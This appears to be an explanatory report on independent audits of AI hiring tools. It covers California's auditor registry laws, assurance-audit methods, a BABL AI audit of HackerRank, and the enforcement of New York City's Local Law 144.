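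An audit of the safeguards an employer uses to comply with California's rules against discrimination in hiring seems to qualify. A journalist's matched-input test would not, because it examines a tool's outputs rather than the company's internal controls. It is less clear whether a hired auditor's work qualifies if it consists only of calculating impact ratios. The ban applies to any "person", but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, so an internal auditor could fall under the ban and be unable to register. The legislature presumably did not intend this, and the agency could clear it up in its regulations.

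The independence rules include the following:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if she has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair her independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- She may not evaluate her own work, such as a control she helped to design.
- Nobody conducting an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.
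- An audit firm may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The client still selects and pays the auditor, and the evidence in *Outsider Oversight* is strongest against this arrangement. An earlier version of the bill would have barred the auditor from working for the client for a year after the audit, but the enacted rule lets her start as soon as her part in the audit ends. The law does not require companies to change auditors. It also does not expressly ban auditors from selling other services to a client, though the general rule on business relationships may cover some cases.

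Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This fits the prediction in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditors would be among the main forces shaping the field, along with standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.

AB 1405 does more to improve the quality of reports. The auditor must describe anything within the audit's scope that she did not assess, and any material gaps in her evidence or access. She must keep the supporting documents for ten years, and may not stop her employees from reporting violations to the authorities. Members of the public can also report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require the auditor or the client to publish it, or the client to fix the problems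 it describes.

Registration is also much weaker than accreditation, in which an official body checks that an auditor is competent. California has to state on its registry that listing an auditor is not an endorsement. In the established audit systems that *Outsider Oversight* surveyed, accreditation exists wherever the audited party chooses and pays an outside auditor.

The second law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The designation is for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. Designated auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on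 the result, and they must reach their conclusions free from those companies' control.

No company has to hire such an organisation. An early version of the law would have encouraged companies to do so by giving them immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The enacted law has no such immunity. Illinois does require annual independent audits, but only of major developers of the most advanced AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An ordinary hiring vendor would therefore not be covered.

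At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's registry of AI auditors premature. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the Chamber argued that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage uneven audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work gives the public confidence in financial statements, and called the bill a good first step.

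The comparison with accountants doesn't answer the Chamber's objection, because accountants already have detailed standards to follow. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

A better reply to the Chamber is that every registered auditor has to file the procedure and standards she uses, and the agency will publish them, apart from trade secrets. Clients will be able to compare auditors even without an agreed standard. SB 813 also requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards by January 2028, a year before the deadline for the registry. But this requirement covers only verification organisations. AB 1405 allows the agency to set further standards for other auditors but doesn't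 require it to. Unless the agency does so, the Chamber's objection will still apply to most auditors when the registry opens.

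## How an external auditor turns tests into an opinion

Accountants have detailed rules for turning evidence into an *assurance opinion*, an auditor's signed, written conclusion on whether stated claims meet the audit criteria. Some auditors of hiring tools have begun to borrow these rules. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool claims that women's impact ratio for one job last year was 0.86. The auditor needs a criterion for how the vendor should calculate that figure, evidence of what happened to the applicants, and a procedure for checking the figure against the evidence.

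The value of an opinion depends on the claim being audited. If the tool recommended 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio was 0.67 and the claim of 0.86 is false. But if the vendor had claimed 0.67, the auditor could have confirmed it without reservation, and the vendor could advertise that opinion even though the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Readers should therefore look first at what the company claimed.

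### Checking the company's test or running a new one

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which contains the international rules for assurance work outside financial statements, distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In a *direct engagement*, the auditor takes the measurements herself. In an *attestation engagement*, someone else, usually the company, takes them and the auditor checks the result. Running her own test gives the vendor fewer chances to shape the outcome, but checking is cheaper if the vendor has already tested the tool properly.

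Checking can be shallow or deep. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the United States regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies, defines several procedures that carry over easily to a bias test:

| Procedure | What the auditor does | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Inquiry** | Asks the vendor's analysts how they ran the test | Whatever they leave out or get wrong |
| **Inspection** | Reads the report and the files behind it | Mistakes that the files don't reveal |
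| **Observation** | Watches an analyst do the calculation | What analysts do when nobody is watching |
| **Recalculation** | Divides one selection rate by the other again | Applicants missing from the data |
| **Reperformance** | Repeats the whole analysis independently | Records that the vendor withheld |

The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence. Recalculation is better, but its reliability depends on the data used. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the vendor dropped 225 rejected women from its data. The tool then appears to have recommended 200 of 775 women, or 25.8%, and dividing that by the men's 30% gives the 0.86 that the vendor claimed. The auditor would discover the omission only by comparing the data with a full log of applications.

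### Enough evidence, and the right kind

The PCAOB requires evidence to be *sufficient*, meaning there is enough of it, and *appropriate*, meaning it is both relevant and reliable. The standard is about company accounts, so applying it to a bias test requires some adaptation.

Evidence from a bias test is sufficient if it includes enough applicants from each group, for each job, to detect a disparity that matters. The auditor should seek more evidence when the risk of error is higher, such as when the vendor has just replaced its model or the ratio is close to 0.8. But more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If software guessed the applicants' race from their names and was often wrong, adding more applicants classified the same way would improve the evidence little.

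The relevance of audit evidence depends on the design of the check, its timing and its level of detail. A name test gives poor support for a claim about selection rates, as do last year's results for a claim about this year's model. The Federal Register notice (2024) of amendments to AS 1105 stresses that evidence must be broken down finely enough. In hiring, this means breaking results down by job, since the adverse impact at 82 of pymetrics' positions did not show in pooled figures.

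A vendor has a motive to understate a disparity, so the auditor should start from the log of applications and look for each applicant in the test data. If she started from the test data instead, she would find every applicant in the log and not notice the 225 women missing from the test data.

Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a source independent of the company, or if the auditor obtained it herself. So an export she draws from the employer's system is better than a spreadsheet from the vendor. If she has to use the vendor's data, she should test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so. If she checks only some of the files, she has to pick them at random before she can generalise, because fifty rejections chosen for looking suspicious may reveal a problem but can't show how common it is.

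### Materiality and levels of assurance

An auditor's opinion covers only *material* misstatements, which are errors or omissions that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended users. If the true impact ratio is 0.79 and the vendor reports 0.81, the error is small but material, because it hides a breach of the four-fifths rule. Reporting 0.97 instead of 0.95 probably isn't material. Under ISAE 3000, auditors weigh the nature of an error as well as its size, including how many people it affects, whether it bears on compliance with the law, and whether it was intentional. Small errors can also be material in combination.

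Materiality concerns errors in the claim, and an accurately reported ratio of 0.67 contains none. It also depends on the intended users. An auditor writing for employers may treat as trivial a mistake that would matter a great deal to a rejected applicant.

An opinion also comes with one of two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states positively that the claim is correct. For *limited assurance*, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to her attention that suggests a material misstatement. For the hiring tool, limited assurance might mean interviewing the analysts and checking that their figures are consistent, while reasonable assurance would usually require tracing applicants back to the original records. Materiality is the same at both levels. Neither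 level is a probability, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean 95% confidence.

If the auditor finds a problem, she can modify her opinion. A *qualified* opinion accepts the claim except for a specified matter, and an *adverse* one rejects it because the misstatement is both material and pervasive. If she can't get enough evidence, she can issue a *disclaimer*, which states that she has reached no conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, an adverse conclusion is also appropriate if she discovers that the criteria themselves produce materially and pervasively biased information.

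### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt these rules to software. They call the result a *criterion audit*, an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets a law or another set of norms. The auditor first breaks the law down into conditions specific enough for her to decide clearly, on the evidence she can get, whether the system satisfies each one. The audit then has five steps:

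1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does and what testing it has undergone.
2. **Documents.** The company submits evidence for each criterion. She asks for more where she needs it, and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. **Verification.** She checks whether the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or having an analyst repeat a calculation in front of her.
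4. **Publication.** She publishes a report stating whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and her formal opinion. The company may first check it for factual errors.
5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

The second and third steps describe an attestation engagement, which Lam and colleagues call *indirect verification*. They also allow *direct assessment*, in which the auditor runs the tests, and concede that it may protect better against rubber-stamping. They favour indirect verification for companies with internal audit teams and many systems to check, because the external auditor can reuse the internal team's work.

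Besides the two types of engagement, the framework borrows financial auditing's rules on evidence, its idea of material misstatement and its signed opinion. It cannot borrow the institutions that support them because, as Lam and colleagues acknowledge, AI auditing has no established accreditation and no agreed set of opinions comparable to "qualified" or "adverse". They also warn that readers may find a simple pass or fail hard to interpret, although the framework's own procedure ends in a pass-or-fail certificate.

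The framework's criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools cover the disparate-impact analysis that the law requires. They also cover governance and risk assessment, which the law doesn't require. The audited company must have someone accountable for bias who can influence changes to the product, and it must have assessed the risks from the viewpoint of several affected groups. Everyone who wrote the framework works for BABL AI, which sells these audits. They disclose this and say that wider adoption of audits is in their business interest.

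### A clean opinion on a plagiarism detector

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) shows what the method produces. Employers use HackerRank to give applicants coding tests, and the system flags those whose behaviour during the test suggests they had outside help. According to HackerRank, the system never rejects anyone automatically, and employers can replay a candidate's work before deciding.

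HackerRank ran the bias test itself and claimed that its methods, controls and results met the criteria. BABL AI inspected the documents and samples of the test data, interviewed employees, and watched some of the analysis. For the risk assessment, the evidence was a spreadsheet, notes and testimony from the people who took part. BABL AI lists these procedures as examples, so it may have done more, but the list doesn't include repeating the test independently.

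On 22 July 2024 BABL AI gave its opinion, with reasonable assurance, that the testing and results were "in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". HackerRank passed all three sections. These are the main results by race, with the flag rates added:

| Group | Applicants | Not flagged | Flagged | Impact ratio as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hispanic or Latino** | 1,127 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.000 |
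| **Asian** | 1,184 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0.971 |
| **White** | 1,797 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.900 |
| **Black** | 1,070 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.866 |

The impact ratios look favorable because HackerRank defined the positive outcome as not being flagged. That choice is defensible, since an applicant who isn't flagged remains under consideration. But the system flagged Black applicants 1.7 times as often as Hispanic applicants, a difference that chance does not plausibly explain (*z* ≈ 5.9). HackerRank still passed the criterion on statistical significance, because that criterion only requires the company to use the right test and sets no limit on the result.

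The results also don't show how often the flags were right. To find out, someone would have to compare false accusations by group, which the criteria don't require.

The published figures contain several errors. Dividing 0.762 by 0.860 gives 0.886, not the printed 0.866. A second table, which splits applicants by both race and sex, lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, but the first table has only 1,070 Black applicants in total. In the first table, the system flagged white applicants more often than Asian applicants, but in the second it flagged about 23% of Asian men and women and only 16% to 17% of white men and women. The second table also has 1,621 Asian applicants, while the first has 1,184. Somebody probably swapped the labels "White" and "Asian" in one of the tables.

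Somebody may have introduced these mistakes when copying the report to HackerRank's help pages. None of them would move a ratio below 0.8, so a regulator interested only in the four-fifths rule could reasonably call them immaterial. But an Asian applicant who reads the wrong table will draw the wrong conclusion about how the system treats Asian applicants. A few minutes of recalculation would have caught the mistakes.

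The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern. HackerRank did not have applicants' own statements of their race and sex, so it used open-source software to guess both from their names. Its reason was that no data had to go to another vendor, which helps protect privacy but doesn't show that the guesses were accurate. Wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose a system passes 90% of one group and 70% of another, a ratio of 0.78. If the groups are the same size and the software assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates become 86% and 74%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. HackerRank passed a criterion that requires the company to account for such errors in its ratios, but the published tables give no margins of error.

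The data were also fairly old, covering November 2022 to February 2023. HackerRank last ran the test in May 2023, fourteen months before the opinion. The criteria allow a test more than a year old at the start of the audit if the company can justify relying on it.

BABL AI drew attention to the guessed labels and the limited data in an *emphasis of matter*, a passage that warns readers without changing the opinion. It also excluded age, disability and every other characteristic besides race and sex from the audit. It did not certify the system as "bias-free" or decide whether the New York law applied to it. Because of these limits, the opinion covers how HackerRank tested its system but provides very little evidence about whether the system is fair.

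### What the technical standards prescribe

BABL AI said it wrote its own criteria because there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. More documents now exist, but they mostly describe methods or management processes.

Two international documents deal with methods. *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027* (CEN-CENELEC, 2023) covers several ways to measure bias, including demographic parity, which compares selection rates, and equalized odds, which compares error rates. As a technical report, it does not require anyone to use a particular measure. A technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) offers techniques for reducing unwanted bias, so it is more useful to developers than to auditors.

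The most relevant document is a draft European standard, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), which DIN, the German standards body, lists with a date of November 2026. It is meant to set requirements for assessing and treating bias under the AI Act. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification, which could give companies a large say in what counts as a problem.

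Other standards concern management. CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) covers how a provider organises its work, and the formal vote on it closed in June. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft whose public consultation in Germany ended on 11 November. An ISO standard (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. Good management does not rule out unequal outcomes, since a well-managed vendor could still have a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.67.

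None of these documents states a maximum disparity. Mittelstadt (2024) predicted this in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for Europe's equality bodies. Standards bodies, in which industry has a strong voice, face doubts about their democratic legitimacy and are reluctant to settle moral questions. Mittelstadt expects them to explain how to measure a gap without deciding whether it is unlawful. Standards bodies are right to leave that decision to legislators and courts. But a provider that follows the European Union's official standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act's corresponding requirements, and this presumption could apply before anybody has judged whether the provider's disparity is acceptable.

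ISAE 3000 also requires the criteria to be available to the report's intended users, but some are sold at prices few rejected applicants will pay to find out what an auditor's "pass" means. ISO charges 135 Swiss francs for its specification on unwanted bias, and the draft on risk management costs at least €173.40.

### Audit-washing

Critics fear that opinions like this let companies take credit for fairness without becoming fairer. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this *audit-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. In one of its examples, Google submitted an outside privacy assessment that measured the company against its own goals. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against several Google services during the same period.

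The German Marshall Fund's longer example is the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned in 2018. The auditors were clearly independent, and their 89-page report of July 2020 sharply criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. But they had no predetermined standard for success or failure, and nothing obliged the company to act. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. The Fund concludes that auditors need clear common standards so that others can compare and replicate their audits.

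The best defence of the criterion audit is that outsiders can check its result against stated criteria. If two vendors undergo the same audit, an employer can see which criteria each met. If an auditor passes a company that should have failed, critics can point to the criterion she misapplied, and she can't defend the result by citing her general impression of the company. Readers can find the errors and gaps in the HackerRank summary, for example, only because BABL AI set out its criteria and HackerRank published them with the results.

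Fixed criteria can still be weak. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, and that companies can study published criteria to game them. Even conscientious auditors depend on records that may not exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson report in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that AI developers often treat documentation as optional.

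The critics are largely right about BABL AI's criteria. A tool with an impact ratio below 0.8, even one as low as 0.6, could still pass if the company justifies the group's disadvantage with a reason the auditor finds compelling. Merely explaining the disadvantage is not enough, but no criterion requires the company to reduce the disparity.

But this is a fault in the criteria, and legislators could correct it without changing the five steps. They could require the ratio for each job to be above a set floor, with a confidence interval narrow enough to show it, and require the auditor to report any job with too few applicants as untested. A company that couldn't meet the floor would then have to change its tool to pass, even if it had documented its test well.

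## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, revised them twice after public comment, and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

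### Which tools and auditors qualify

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rule, it does so only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

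Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool. In the hiring example, the recruiter looks only at applicants above the cut-off, so the law applies. If a second employer buys the same tool but gives the score and the recruiter's opinion of the résumé equal weight, the law doesn't apply, although an applicant could still be rejected because of a low score. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it.

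Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates it, because employers need not provide an alternative under the rule.

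The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own tool. The employer is still responsible for making sure an audit took place.

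### What the auditor has to calculate

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories produce 23 impact ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate* instead of the selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

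The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose the hiring tool scores 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women above the median. The women's impact ratio based on scoring rates is 1.0. But only 300 men and 200 women score above the employer's higher cut-off and advance, so the women's impact ratio based on selection rates is 0.67. If the auditor treats the product as a scoring tool, the employer can publish the ratio of 1.0.

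The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's example audit, this exception could remove the only one of the 23 ratios that is below 0.8. That ratio is 0.789, for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, who make up 0.7% of the applicants. The group's small size is a good statistical reason for caution, since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the number of applicants in an omitted category and their selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

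Applicants whose sex or race is unknown do not enter the calculations at all. The auditor only has to report how many there were.

No audit result counts as failing under Local Law 144, which, according to the department's guidance, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". A second example audit in the rule, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", has impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those ratios and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. It might still violate federal, state or city discrimination law. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's discrimination law.

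### Which data the auditor may use

The auditor normally has to use *historical data*, which come from real use of the tool and may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum for the employer's share of the data, and according to the guidance, the companies need not have been hiring for the same type of job. Pooling can therefore hide adverse impact at one employer, as it did in pymetrics' figures.

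If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use *test data*, which the rule defines as any data that is not historical. The department has set no standard for statistical significance or for the quality of test data. The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where that data came from.

The guidance also lets employers use test data if they don't collect demographic information, which gives them less reason to start collecting it. But it forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex with software, a method HackerRank used in the test that BABL AI approved.

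### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how many employers were publishing the documents soon after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for them as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about documents the search might have missed.

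The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

These figures look like evidence of mass disobedience, but they are not. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a document might be missing, and only some of them would break the law:

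| Why the students found nothing | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| **The employer uses no automated tool** | No |
| **It uses one but has not heard of the law** | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| **It has decided that the law does not cover its tool** | Only if it is wrong |
| **It is still looking for an auditor** | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| **It has an audit but is keeping the results private** | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
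| **It sends the notice by email or post** | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| **It has put the documents somewhere hard to find** | Probably, because they have to be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. An outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law, because she doesn't know which of them the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers may also do more than the law requires. One published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

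The published results may be an unusually favourable sample. After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 reports, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

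Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more. They acknowledge that their data cannot prove that employers are hiding results. But given this incentive and the auditors' accounts, the published ratios are a poor basis for estimating how fair hiring tools are in general.

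### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The team, from the ACLU and several universities, collected every report it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and position, though the position was often unnamed. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were available only to people who had saved them.

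In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, whereas the other study's nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios. An audit has up to 23 required ratios, so if 3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and they were spread at random, about half of the audits would contain at least one. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller than in comparisons of men with women and chance produces low ratios more easily. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

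Just over half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have missed the annual deadline, but some may have stopped using the tool, in which case they didn't need a new audit.

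Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the rest, the type was unclear. Some of the test data were worthless. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would on average give every group the same result however biased the real tool was. The historical data had problems too. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some of the same underlying results. The rule allows employers to share data, but readers cannot tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that published it.

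The most serious problem is missing demographic information, which affected 83% of the audits. Some had no race or sex on record for far more applicants than they had it for. To show how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *a* people in the group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

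$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose a tool selected 225 of 450 men and 216 of 450 women, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.96. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 216/550 and the ratio would be 0.79. If it selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.15.

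With this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the applicants whose demographics are unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages show that a ratio above 0.8 can be weak evidence when many applicants' demographics are unknown, but neither estimates how many tools are actually below the threshold. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting the selection rate among these applicants, but the law doesn't require it.

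Vendors and auditors sometimes greatly overstated what the audits showed. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools whose audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, has the fullest account of the methods. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and conducted the HireVue audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

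The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department also asks people who complain to name the tool and describe the suspected violation, which is hard for an applicant who never received a notice.

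The department had also checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to give technical help.

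The 17 are potential violations, and several may concern the same company. But the comparison is damaging, because Cornell and the ACLU had already identified these companies as having published audits, and checking them requires little more than reading the documents against the rule. Such checks also miss employers that use a covered tool and publish nothing, which are probably the worse offenders.

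The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, closer review of the audits and more use of the technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and misses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

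The department could enforce the law more actively without new legislation. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

The department has since become more assertive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, 2026) reports that Levine testified at a city council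 hearing in October and that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is uncertain whether this extends to hiring audits. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet, but warned employers not to take comfort from that.

### What a reader can learn from a summary

A published summary that follows the rule gives the number of applicants in each group, which makes it more useful than the headline ratios alone. In the rule's first example audit, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The printed ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. With the counts, a reader can run the standard test for two proportions and find that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap (*z* ≈ 2.6).

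An applicant usually can't tell from the audit summary whether the disparity affects the job she wants. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job or position in 62% of the audits, and a pooled ratio would not show the disparity for a particular job anyway. The summary also doesn't have to give the employer's cut-off or identify the version of the tool, so the figures may no longer describe the system that will assess her.

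The law doesn't require auditors to calculate error rates. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and half of the women, but the women it rejects are mostly qualified and the men it rejects are mostly not. Every required ratio for sex is 1.0. An auditor would need evidence of who could do the job to discover the difference, and the required calculations don't use that evidence.

The required categories also omit age and disability, because the law takes them from a federal form on which employers report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. A tool could reject every applicant over 55 and still have perfect impact ratios. Auditors may examine more than the law demands, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly all kept to the required categories.

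Even with a complete summary, an applicant would not know whether to ask for a human reviewer. Wright and colleagues point out that employers don't have to publish selection rates for their human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

The best argument for the law is that it creates a public record where there was none. Gerchick and colleagues found the random scores and missing applicants in audits that the law had made public, and the state auditors used published results to check the department's work. Wright and colleagues criticise the law, but think it may do most good by forcing employers to measure their tools, record the results and ask whether they need the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York in order to comply.

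This defence is persuasive, but the record is useful only if it is accurate and people can find it. Employers only have to keep a summary online for six months after they last use a tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcement agency before using the tool, and that the agency keep all audits, including old ones, in one public place. Filing would make it easy to see which audits had expired, but it would not expose employers that wrongly believe they are exempt. Wright and colleagues therefore also want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

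Connecticut's new law, SB5, borrows from New York's but relies on notices instead of audits, as Cunningham and Witt explain. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants the name and purpose of a tool and what data it analyses. Applicants will learn more about how the software works than many do in New York, but they will have no selection rates to check.

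## How courts and regulators use audit results

An applicant who sues over a hiring tool has to persuade a judge that her complaint deserves a hearing, then that the defendant should hand over records, then that her expert's analysis is reliable, and finally that the defendant broke the law. An audit can help at each stage, but the evidence has to be stronger as the case goes on.

### Starting a case

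Defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. At this stage the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so a very small test can be enough to keep the case alive. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hires English tutors, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had applied again with the same details and a more recent date of birth, and got an interview. A single pair of matched applications can reveal a fixed age limit like this, though it proves little about a tool whose answers vary. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

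*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case against a vendor of screening tools, began without any test of the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and never received an offer (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). These rejections would be weak evidence at trial, because he can't see who else applied or why each employer turned him down. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent.

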